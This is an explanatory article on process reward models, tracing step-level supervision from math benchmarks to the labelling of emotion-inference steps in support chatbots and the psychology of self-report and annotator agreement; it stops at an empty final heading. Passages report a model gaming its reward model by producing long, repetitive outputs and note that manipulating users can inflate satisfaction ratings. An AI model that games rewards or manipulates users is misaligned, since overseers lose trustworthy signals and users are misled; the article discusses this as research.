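# Process supervision for inferring other people's emotions when there is no ground truth

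## How step-by-step supervision works and what an emotion-inference step is

Process supervision trains a language model with feedback on each step of its written reasoning, not only on its final answer. Researchers developed it on mathematics problems, where anyone can check a step by redoing the calculation. Developers of emotional-support chatbots have since begun to apply it to reasoning about people. Such a chatbot writes a few lines of analysis before it replies, and one of them, the emotion-inference step, states what the user feels, for instance "the user feels relieved but still anxious". During training, a person or another model must mark that line as correct or incorrect. Only the user has direct access to the feeling, and someone else usually does the marking, so it is unclear whether the marks can be valid and what a model learns from them.

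### Rewarding an answer and rewarding its steps

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates text, receives a number (the reward) for it, and shifts towards text that earns more. People cannot score every output that this takes, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score that a person or an answer key would give. A small problem shows what such a model can learn to predict. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, sells 10 rolls and packs the rest in bags of two. How many bags does she fill? Suppose a language model writes:

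1. 4 × 6 = 24, so she has 24 rolls.
2. 24 − 10 = 15, so 15 rolls remain.
3. 15 rolls fill 7 bags of two. The answer is 7.

Step 2 is wrong, because 14 rolls remain. The answer is right all the same, since 14 rolls also fill 7 bags.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. A grader or a program compares the 7 with the answer key and marks the whole solution correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from many such marks to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, and its labels don't record the slip in step 2. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, marking step 1 True and step 2 False. A process reward model (PRM) learns from these labels to predict whether a step is correct. The distinction between the two kinds of reward model goes back to Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*.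 Step 3 is harder to label because it follows correctly from a false premise. Uesato and colleagues count everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, while Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stop labelling at the first wrong step.

### From step labels to a reward

Let *y* be the label of a step, 1 for True and 0 for False, and let *r* be the probability that the PRM assigns to that step being correct, given the problem and the steps before it. For a solution with *K* steps, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives in this form:

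$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right]$$

For step 2 of the baker's problem the label is 0, so only the right-hand term counts. A PRM that rates the step 0.9 likely to be correct has a loss of about 2.3, and one that rates it 0.05 has a loss of about 0.05. Training to reduce this loss over many thousands of steps moves the predictions towards the labels, which are the only thing in the formula that defines "correct".

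Once trained, the PRM can score steps that no grader has seen. One use is to have the language model write several solutions to the same problem and keep the one the PRM scores highest. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities the PRM gives its steps. If the PRM gives the three steps above 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution scores 0.04. A rival solution with "14 rolls remain" might receive 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97, for a score of 0.91. Both solutions end in 7, so an answer key could not separate them.

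The other use is to train the language model itself, often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes above-average outputs more probable and below-average ones less probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. In the process version, the reward model scores every step, and each token receives the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards.

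*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes process supervision as a loop in which step data train a PRM, the PRM improves the language model, and the improved model produces new step data. A systematic error in the labels can therefore pass into the model's behaviour and from there into the next round of data.

### Where step labels come from

Step labels usually come from one of three sources, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The oldest source is human annotators, who read the problem and mark the steps. Uesato and colleagues' annotators also had a reference solution. Human annotation is slow and expensive, and much of the later research looks for ways to avoid it.

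One way to label steps is to sample continuations of the solution, a technique also called Monte Carlo estimation. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a "completer" model takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times. The step's label depends on how often these attempts reach the known right answer. Zhang and colleagues sample eight continuations. Their "hard" label counts a step as correct if at least one of the eight succeeds, and their "soft" label is the share that succeed. Both labels can fail in the baker's problem, where all eight continuations from the false step "15 rolls remain" could well end in the right answer, 7 bags, and give that step the highest score. Zhang and colleagues explain that the technique estimates the chance of later success, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. The technique also requires a known right answer. *Scaling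 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the estimate removes the need for a human annotator but "remains anchored to the final target".

The remaining source is a judging model, a large language model instructed to grade each step. For example, *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate steps as good, neutral or bad. A judge can work without an answer key, which makes it attractive for conversation. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a judge for multi-turn dialogue because sampling continuations would require real users to reply, even though the judge's labels are noisier.

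A support chat has no record of the correct emotions either, so only the human annotator and the judging model can assess each step. Both read the conversation without having taken part in it.

### A step about someone's feelings

A person tells a support chatbot that holidays always make her sad and that this year she is spending them alone. The chatbot suggests a few ways to pass the time in company, including online strategy games. She ends the chat with "Thank you so much, I'll try that". Before replying, the model writes out its reasoning, which includes the line "The seeker now feels happy." ("Seeker" is the usual word in this research for the person looking for support.) This case is adapted from an annotation example in *PEER*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025). In the original, the annotator, not the model, inferred that the seeker was happy, and marked the model's gloomier line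 False on that basis.

A line like this is an emotion-inference step, a reasoning step that states what another person feels. A grader can check a more ordinary step, such as "The seeker is alone for the holidays", against what she said in the transcript, but can't check there whether she is happy. She may be happy, or she may feel relieved for the moment but as lonely as before underneath. She may look forward to the games and still dread the evening. Or she may have decided that the chatbot has nothing more to offer and be thanking it out of politeness. Her last message fits all of these possibilities, so a grader who marks the step True has picked one of them.

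Two graders who disagree about 24 − 10 can settle it by counting out the rolls, but they have no such procedure for checking the step about the seeker. They can only reread the same few lines of chat and argue about what people usually mean by such thanks. Only the seeker has direct access to the state that the step describes. Her own account of it might be vague, or even mistaken, but it draws on something the graders do not have.

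Developers are already training systems on steps of this kind. *CARE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to strengthen a support model's reasoning chains, which are meant to help it interpret the seeker's psychological state. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), each chain has four parts, including "Emotion". Wang and colleagues give half a point of reward for every reasoning step that their reward model labels True.

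GRPO trains the model to agree with such a judgement. Suppose the model produces four analyses of the seeker's last message. Two call her happy, two call her relieved but lonely, and the reward model favours "happy". Counting the emotion step alone, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the normalized scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to read thanks as happiness, whatever this seeker felt. This also affects its replies, because it tends to say a friendly goodbye to a seeker it reads as happy and ask another question if it reads her as lonely. A companion chatbot has to make the same kind of inference whenever a user tells it about a bad day.

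### Reliability, validity and kappa

Psychologists who study how people read each other's emotions use several terms that apply here. The target is the person whose feelings are in question, here the seeker. An observer is anyone, human or model, who infers those feelings from outside, so the chatbot and the judging model are both observers. An annotator is an observer paid to label data. A self-report is the target's own statement or rating of what she felt. The criterion is the standard for judging whether an inference is right. For the rolls, the criterion is arithmetic. For the seeker, it could be her self-report or the majority view of several annotators, and the same step can be True under one and False under the other.

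*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement and accepts that the truth behind a label may be unobservable or contested. It distinguishes reliability, which is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, which is whether the result captures what it is meant to capture. Labels can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Two annotators who both take every "thank you" for happiness will give identical labels today and next month, but if half of the seekers were only being polite, half of those labels are wrong.

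A common test of validity is criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as the correlation of a score with an external criterion. According to *AutoMetrics* (2025), the most widely used criterion in language processing has been human labels. That is reasonable for many tasks, but the labels for an emotion-inference step usually come from other observers and not from the target, so comparing scores with them measures how far observers agree with each other.

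Researchers often express such agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. The table below shows how two annotators label the same 20 emotion-inference steps. The counts come from a worked example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* by Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), where two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal.

| | Annotator B: True | Annotator B: False | Total |
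|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: True | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Annotator A: False | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The annotators agree on 11 + 6 = 17 steps, or 85%. Some of that would happen even if neither of them read the chats. A uses True for 70% of the steps and B for 55%, so two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would both say True in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of cases and both say False in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

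$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.69$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If both annotators marked 90% of the steps True, chance alone would yield 82% agreement, and the same 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. This version, for two annotators, is Cohen's kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that the usual approach for more than two is to average the agreement over all pairs. Fleiss's kappa, a common coefficient for larger groups, does this.

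The same formula can measure target-observer agreement, which is the agreement between an annotator and the people whose feelings the steps describe. In an invented example, all 20 seekers later report what they felt, and their reports confirm 10 of the 20 steps: 7 of the 14 that annotator A marked True and 3 of the 6 that A marked False. A's labels therefore match the reports on 7 True steps and 3 False ones, or 10 of 20. Chance agreement is also 50%, so kappa is 0, even though observer agreement, between A and B, is still 0.69.

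## Experiments in mathematics, where steps can be checked

Two studies comparing process and outcome supervision in mathematics, one from DeepMind in 2022 and one from OpenAI in 2023, shaped later work. Their results seem to disagree at first.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Their process-based version was trained to imitate every step of solutions written by people. Their outcome-based version used only five worked examples. It generated 96 solutions to each training problem, kept those that ended in the right number, trained on them and repeated the cycle.

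Each version attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer. The two versions were wrong about equally often. Annotators then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each version and found far more faulty steps in those from the outcome-based version (see the first two rows of the table).

| Training and choice of answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
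|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions, outcome reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating written solutions, PRM chooses | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The right-hand column is noisy. Its first two rates fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if a fault counts only when both annotators of a solution saw it, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one annotator is enough.

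In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculates 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Training on final answers reinforces the false statement along with the rest of the solution.

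The lower half of the table shows that, surprisingly, using an outcome reward model to choose among the solutions removed most of the faulty steps, even though the model had never seen a step label. Its scores for individual steps agreed 85% of the time with the human step labels, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may hold only in domains like mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

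Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and built their reward models from GPT-4. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were what the researchers call convincing wrong answers, which the current PRM scored highly even though the final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so human labels on these solutions were more useful for training it.

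A fixed language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one. The process reward model (PRM) picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The PRM also beat the outcome reward model on questions from recent school and competition exams, 72.9% to 63.8%.

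The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the difference in their performance may not be due only to the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. The models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200.

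Lightman and colleagues think step labels barely improved final answers in Uesato and colleagues' 2022 study because there were too few of them. In Lightman and colleagues' curves, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the 2022 study had compared a little of the first with a lot of the second. Its PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, while its outcome reward model had 96 for every training problem. The PRM's dataset was so small that the model started as a copy of the outcome reward model. The studies also emphasized different measures. The 2022 study found a large difference in the reasoning steps, while Lightman and colleagues graded only final answers. Step labels seem to improve the reasoning whether there are few or many, and to improve the answers too when there are enough of them.

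### How far the human labels could be trusted

Both teams were careful about their labellers. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates and accepted 21. The test used solutions for which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. The team later discarded the labels of four annotators who often disagreed with the others. The remaining annotators agreed on the location of the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. That figure is slightly inflated, because the team had used the same solutions to identify the four.

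Agreement was much worse in the final evaluation, where annotators read solutions with right answers and judged whether the whole chain of reasoning was sound. They agreed on 87% of solutions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Together these figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%, which is high because nearly all of the solutions were sound. Uesato and colleagues explain that a fault behind a right answer can be subtle, whereas a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear-cut mistake.

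The labellers who produced the most trustworthy step labels in the field also knew the correct final answer to each problem. Lightman and colleagues showed it to them because it can help labellers resolve their own misunderstandings. They withheld the reference solution, which Uesato and colleagues' annotators had, so as not to favour one route to the answer.

### What sampled continuations measure

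Many later PRMs learn from sampled continuations instead of human labels. Under the "hard" rule, one success in eight is enough for the label True. If each continuation independently has a chance *p* of reaching the right answer, the step receives that label with probability

$$P(\text{True}) = 1 - (1-p)^8$$

In a hard competition problem, the sampling model might find the answer only one time in ten from a correct opening step. The formula then gives that step a 57% chance of the label True and a 43% chance of the label False. A false step has the same chances if its error later cancels out or gets corrected one time in ten. More sampling cannot separate the two steps, because their chances of success are equal. A stronger sampling model might succeed half the time from the same correct step, which would raise the step's chance of the label True to 99.6%.

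*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to reduce the amount of sampling needed. The method samples continuations from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and if none does, it looks in the first half. A 16-step solution takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. The method assumes that a solution cannot recover from an error. When one does, as the baker's did, the search looks in the wrong half.

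Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on sampled, human and judge-made labels. Sampled labels gave the best results for picking one of eight solutions by its final answer, and human labels the worst. For locating errors, human labels gave the best results and sampled labels the worst, even though the human-labelled dataset was the smallest and the sampled one the largest. One would expect this if sampled labels measure the chance of success.

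ProcessBench tests error location with 3,400 problems and solutions in which people have marked the earliest mistake, if there is one. Its F1 score is high only if a model is accurate on both faulty and sound solutions. In a comparison in *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, trained on sampled labels, scored 31.5, and a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5. On the competition problems in the set, the first PRM found the earliest mistake in 18% of the faulty solutions and the second in 48%.

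Some of that gap could come from the underlying language models. However, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists a PRM that combines the *Math-Shepherd* method with the same Qwen model as the human-label version, and it scores only 28.9. Other researchers try to clean up the labels. *SCAN* (2025), for example, accounts for noise in the sampled labels during training, but it still requires an answer key.

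### When training exploits the PRM

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a PRM than choosing among finished solutions, because training keeps shifting the language model towards whatever the PRM scores highly.

Developers accept this risk because checking only the answer often gives a model nothing to learn from on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and GRPO samples eight solutions, all eight fail in 85% of cases. They then get identical rewards, so every score is zero after GRPO subtracts the average. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a small Qwen model received no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH. A PRM can still score the better failed solutions above the worse ones.

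In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using an ordinary PRM for the reward, with no answer checker. The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The outputs became very long, and their repetition score came close to its maximum. The PRM evidently gave high scores to repeated text as well as to real progress.

Their remedy changes what a step can earn. Let *h*ₜ be the predicted probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step *t*, given that everything before it was right. The reward for the step is

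$$r_t = \log(1-h_t)$$

These rewards add up to the logarithm of the predicted probability that the whole solution is right. Each is zero or negative, so an extra sentence can't raise the total. With this reward the model reached 77.8% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, against 71.6% with the ordinary PRM. On the 2024 AIME, a contest with only 30 problems, the figures were 43.3% and 10.0%. The new reward model had learned from labels marking each final answer as correct or incorrect, but it didn't use an answer key while the language model trained.

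Multiplying step scores does not solve the problem either. Agrawal and colleagues report that training directly to maximize the product raises it but leaves the share of correct answers flat. The PRM scores also fit correctness reasonably well on MATH, but on harder sets many correct solutions receive low scores. *VeriGate* therefore relies on the answer checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong solutions, and uses the PRM only when every solution in the group is wrong.

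In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues use a process reward model (PRM) to select solutions for training. They keep right-answer solutions with high average step scores and wrong-answer solutions with low ones. This improved accuracy by more than 4% over methods that blend the process and outcome rewards into one.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats faults such as a bias towards length as symptoms of one problem, which is that training maximizes a stand-in for good reasoning. It adds that merely rewording a text can substantially change a reward model's scores. In mathematics, developers notice when a model is exploiting the reward because accuracy falls while the reward rises. If they had measured only the PRM's reward, the repetitive model would have looked like the best one.

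### Step judgements without step labels

Fan and colleagues later built a training method, TIPS, on the finding that an outcome reward model learns to recognize correct steps on its own. In TIPS, a language model reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its thoughts, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The model receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and no one grades the step labels.

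The step labels still improve. After training on about 3,200 solutions with known outcomes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, well above the PRM trained on human labels. This improvement depends on the written reasoning. In a test on a related model, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the model reasoned before labelling, but by only 0.7 when it gave just the labels.

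Fan and colleagues derive a condition for the effect, in terms of information measured in bits:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the amount of information that the model's written thoughts, *Z*, contain about whether each step is correct, *Y*. *D* stands for whether the final answer is right, and *R* for what the model has already encoded before it starts to write. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome still is when the model starts to write. The second subtracts the uncertainty that comes from mistaken verdicts, which occur at rate *P*ₑ. The last subtracts any uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who knew which steps were correct.

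Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before the model writes anything, so the first term is 1 bit. Verdicts that are wrong 10% of the time subtract 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing whether each step is correct leaves little uncertainty about the outcome, so the last term might be 0.1 bits. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the last term were 0.6 bits, the right-hand side would be negative and the formula would give no useful lower bound.

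TIPS improved detection of the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average in tasks where a model uses tools to look things up or serve a customer. Fan and colleagues point out that such tasks often fail because of a missing action or thin evidence, with no clearly invalid step to find. The method also went wrong in mathematics with one older Qwen model, which got steadily better at judging whether a solution was correct, while its step labels improved briefly and then got worse. It had apparently learned to recognize a bad solution without finding the mistake.

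### When step labels help in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from steps as the number of steps grows. The main assumption is coverage, which roughly means that the training data include, often enough, the situations a good solver would reach. The result gives some support to the idea that step labels are unnecessary because outcomes can teach a model to judge steps.

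They also prove that an advantage function can serve as an optimal PRM where a verifier or sampled continuations are available. The advantage of a step is how much it changes the expected result. If a step raises the chance of success from 40% to 70%, its advantage is 0.3. The proof justifies using sampled continuations to reach right answers, but not to tell whether a step is true.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, arrives at a less favourable result for outcomes. Each later step blurs the evidence that the final result provides about an earlier one. If a share *η* of the signal survives each step, only *η*ʰ is left after *h* steps. In simplified form, learning from outcomes works as long as

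$$n \cdot \Delta^2 \cdot \eta^h \ge 1$$

where *n* is the number of observed cases and *Δ*² the initial strength of the signal. Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and a signal strength of 0.2. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, the limit is about 47 stages, so the line needs at least one intermediate inspection. If 90% survives, the limit is 72 and a final test is enough. Sampling more continuations helps little when their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

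The two results are compatible because, as Emadi notes, the coverage requirement in this setting grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Long chains can therefore need step labels where short ones do not. A support model's analysis of a message is only a few lines long, so this argument alone gives little reason to label its steps.

Emadi defines process supervision as access to indicators of whether each step is valid, and writes that it "provides the ground truth about each step". A human expert or a formal verifier supplies the indicators, and the proofs take them as given. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the same assumption. In its analysis of when step labels help, a label is 1 if the step is correct. In its running example, an expert or a PRM must mark a compliance assistant's 12 steps of legal reasoning. Neither paper's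 argument for step labels covers labels that record only what an observer believes.

### What a step about feelings lacks

Mathematicians share a rule for when a step is valid, and they can apply a stricter standard if a calculation is in doubt. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step supervision on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that research on PRMs still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. No such rule establishes that someone who says "Thank you so much, I'll try that" is happy or relieved. If graders agreed on one, their labels would become more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

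A second reader can catch a step that contradicts the transcript, but not one that picks the wrong feeling from several that fit it. Even in arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues' annotators had trouble agreeing about steps when there was no wrong final answer to signal a fault. Graders of emotion-inference steps never have that signal, because there is no ground truth to show that the final answer is wrong.

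The support chat also has no final answer. In the mathematics experiments, the final answer guided the human labellers, defined the sampled labels, supplied the reward for TIPS and showed when a PRM had gone wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for AI agents, whose individual actions are not clearly right or wrong, developers estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. In a support chat, the closest thing to an outcome is perhaps the user's satisfaction rating. Uesato and colleagues doubted that such ratings would favour sound steps the way right answers do in mathematics, because manipulating users can also raise their reported satisfaction.

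## What could make a statement about someone's feelings correct

To mark "The seeker now feels happy" True or False, someone first has to decide what would make it correct. It could count as correct because the seeker says she is happy, because most annotators think she is, because the chat supports that reading best, or because replying as if she is happy helps her. These four criteria often agree, but they can disagree. Suppose the woman who is alone for the holidays ends the chat relieved to have something to do, but as lonely as before. She would say so if a researcher asked her in private, but all three annotators who read the transcript take her thanks as a sign that she is happy.

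### The seeker's own account

The line is False by the criterion of self-report. The argument for this criterion is that she has direct access to the feeling and no observer does. Psychologists can check a judgement about a personality trait against several sources, such as friends who have known the person for years, but they can't check a judgement about a passing feeling this way. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, conclude that the criterion for thoughts and feelings has to come, "more or less by necessity", from the person who has them. Research on empathic accuracy, which is how closely an observer's moment-by-moment inferences match the target's self-report, uses the same criterion. Rum and Perry (2020), in *Empathic Accuracy in Clinical Populations*, reviewed 34 such studies,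 all of which scored observers against the target's own account.

In *Introspection of Emotions*, De Vlieger and Giustina argue on philosophical grounds that knowledge of emotions depends on introspection, or attention to one's own experience, and that the most basic stage of introspection comes before any naming. The seeker can notice a heaviness as she closes her laptop before calling it loneliness or dread. An annotator has no access to that stage and must start from the seeker's words.

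Her report is still only evidence about the feeling, and it can be wrong.

### Errors about why and errors about what

The best-known attack on self-knowledge is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They reviewed experiments in which people explained their own judgements and behaviour, and concluded that the explanations were often wrong. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their bad nights and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette just before bed. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people arrive at such reasons by picking a plausible cause, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by observing their own mental processes. On this account, an outsider could often guess the cause just as accurately.

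The line "The seeker feels happy because the chatbot suggested strategy games" contains two claims, that she is happy and that the suggestion made her happy. Her own explanation of her mood may be no better than an annotator's, since both may rely on the common belief that company cheers people up. A single label for the whole line would combine the two claims, even though the one about the cause is doubtful.

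The objection doesn't undermine her authority on whether she is happy, because someone who is wrong about why she feels something may still be right about what she feels. Nisbett and Wilson accept this and grant that a person knows more about her own emotions than any observer does.

Some of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson review make this reply harder to defend. In one, volunteers took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. Some heard a good reason for the repetition, while others heard only that the experimenter was curious. Those who heard the poor reason learned faster the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another, people afraid of snakes listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up when a slide warned of a shock but stayed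 steady when they saw pictures of snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeat, yet they reported no less fear. In most studies of this kind, Nisbett and Wilson found no significant difference in what people reported. They could obtain the correlation between reports and behaviour for only five studies, and it was about zero in each.

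If these people's pain and fear did fall, they failed to report it. But the researchers inferred the change from behaviour, and a person can walk up to a snake more boldly while being just as afraid. The experiments show that what people report can differ from what their behaviour suggests, but not which was the better guide to the feeling.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2008) argues that people make gross errors about their current experience, including their feelings, even when they reflect on it carefully. In his example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He sincerely looks for the anger and finds none, but he is wrong: "My wife reads my face better than I introspect." He also expects most readers to be unsure whether joy always feels the same and whether they feel it in the head or in the body.

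Uncertainty about where joy is felt is not a serious problem for step labels, because the seeker can know that she is lonely without knowing where she feels it. The dishes example is harder, since the mistake there is about whether the emotion is present at all. It is only an anecdote, and Schwitzgebel admits that his self-image got in the way, but he says such distortions are probably typical when people judge their own emotions. A seeker who thinks she copes well could miss her loneliness in the same way. Even so, an annotator is not necessarily a better judge, because the annotator has only a few lines of text from a stranger, whereas Schwitzgebel's wife knew him well and could see his face.

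### When someone asks, and how

A self-report also depends on when the person is asked. Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, proposed that people answer questions about their emotions using whatever knowledge they can still access. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things* (*Feeling and Thinking*) lists the model's four sources from most to least specific: current experience, memory of a particular occasion, beliefs about how such situations usually feel, and beliefs about oneself. The seeker can draw on her current experience as the chat ends, but in January she may have to rely on beliefs. Her opening remark that holidays always make her sad sounds like such a belief.

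Response times support this account. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) describes earlier experiments in which people rated their emotions over periods of different lengths. Up to a few weeks, longer periods took longer to rate, as if people were recalling episodes and adding them up. Beyond that, answers became somewhat faster, which suggests that people had switched to general beliefs. In Robinson and Barrett's own three studies, with 69, 37 and 44 participants, quick answers about long periods matched people's self-esteem more closely than slow answers did. This pattern did not appear when people rated how they felt "right now".

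Even when people are asked about the present, they may report an earlier feeling. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Stone, Schneider and Smyth, 2022) describes a small study in which researchers phoned people during the day, asked them to rate how they felt, and then asked which period they had been thinking of. With minimal training, 68% said they had rated the moment before the call, compared with 98% with more training. Someone who feels no anger at that moment may try to be helpful and report a quarrel from an hour ago.

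Ratings are also hard to compare between people. In a laboratory study that Stone and colleagues discuss, some groups received more painful pressure than others, but the groups' average pain ratings did not differ because people rated each stimulus against the others they had felt. Similarly, two seekers who both call themselves "moderately lonely" may be in quite different states.

A seeker may also know what she feels and choose not to tell. She may thank the chatbot to end the chat politely, and tick "happy" on its feedback form for the same reason. She might answer differently if someone with no stake in the chatbot asked her privately, but better introspection would not change her answer. A developer who wants to use self-reports as labels should therefore ask seekers in confidence, as soon as the chat ends, and should ask what they feel separately from why they feel it.

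### Agreement among observers

The line about the lonely seeker is True by the criterion of consensus, because all three annotators chose "happy". Consensus is easy to obtain and protects against one careless annotator. Psychologists who study judgements of personality have long argued over whether it also means the judgement is accurate.

The psychologist David Funder treats agreement between judges as evidence about a fact that exists apart from them. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, he compares the method to concluding that something is very probably a duck because it looks, walks and quacks like one. For personality, the main signs are that judges agree and that their judgement predicts behaviour. If a student's parents and friends call her conscientious and she then arrives on time for three semesters, they are probably right, though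 this is never certain.

In Funder's realistic accuracy model, a judgement can be accurate only if four things happen: the target does something relevant to the trait, the information is available to the judge, the judge detects it, and the judge uses it correctly. Suppose the seeker's loneliness shows in a long pause and in a sentence that she types and deletes. Both are relevant, but neither is in the transcript, so the information is unavailable to annotators, however many there are. Adding annotators can only correct mistakes in noticing or interpreting what is in the transcript, and only if they don't all make the same mistake.

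People often make the same mistake. In an experiment by Melinda Blackman and Funder, judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of video of someone and then described that person's personality. With more video, the correlation between judges' descriptions hardly changed (0.24 and 0.26), while their correlation with the person's self-description rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder's explanation is that first impressions draw on shared stereotypes, so judges can agree even when they are largely wrong. The assumption that grateful people are happy could likewise lead judges to agree on a wrong answer.

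Prediction is also a weaker check for feelings than for traits. Conscientiousness lasts for years, but the seeker's mood may change within the hour. If she does join an online game that evening, she could be happy or unable to bear the quiet.

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued in 1989 that accuracy is agreement between a judgement and a standard, and that someone has to choose the standard. On this view, preferring the seeker's private report to the majority view of three annotators would itself be a human judgement. *The Truth about Accuracy* draws a related distinction between truth and "operational accuracy", which is how well a statement fits a standard that people in a shared project have set for their purposes. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, discusses a similar choice in research on decisions, where whether people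 seem to judge well depends on whether researchers test their judgements for consistency or for fit with the world.

Kruglanski's argument shows why an accuracy figure for emotion labels means little until the developer names the standard. For a label meant to improve the chatbot's response to the seeker, her own report is a better standard than the annotators' judgment. She is lonely whatever they decided, and she is the one who receives the cheerful goodbye if the chatbot gives one.

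### Whether there is a fact to label

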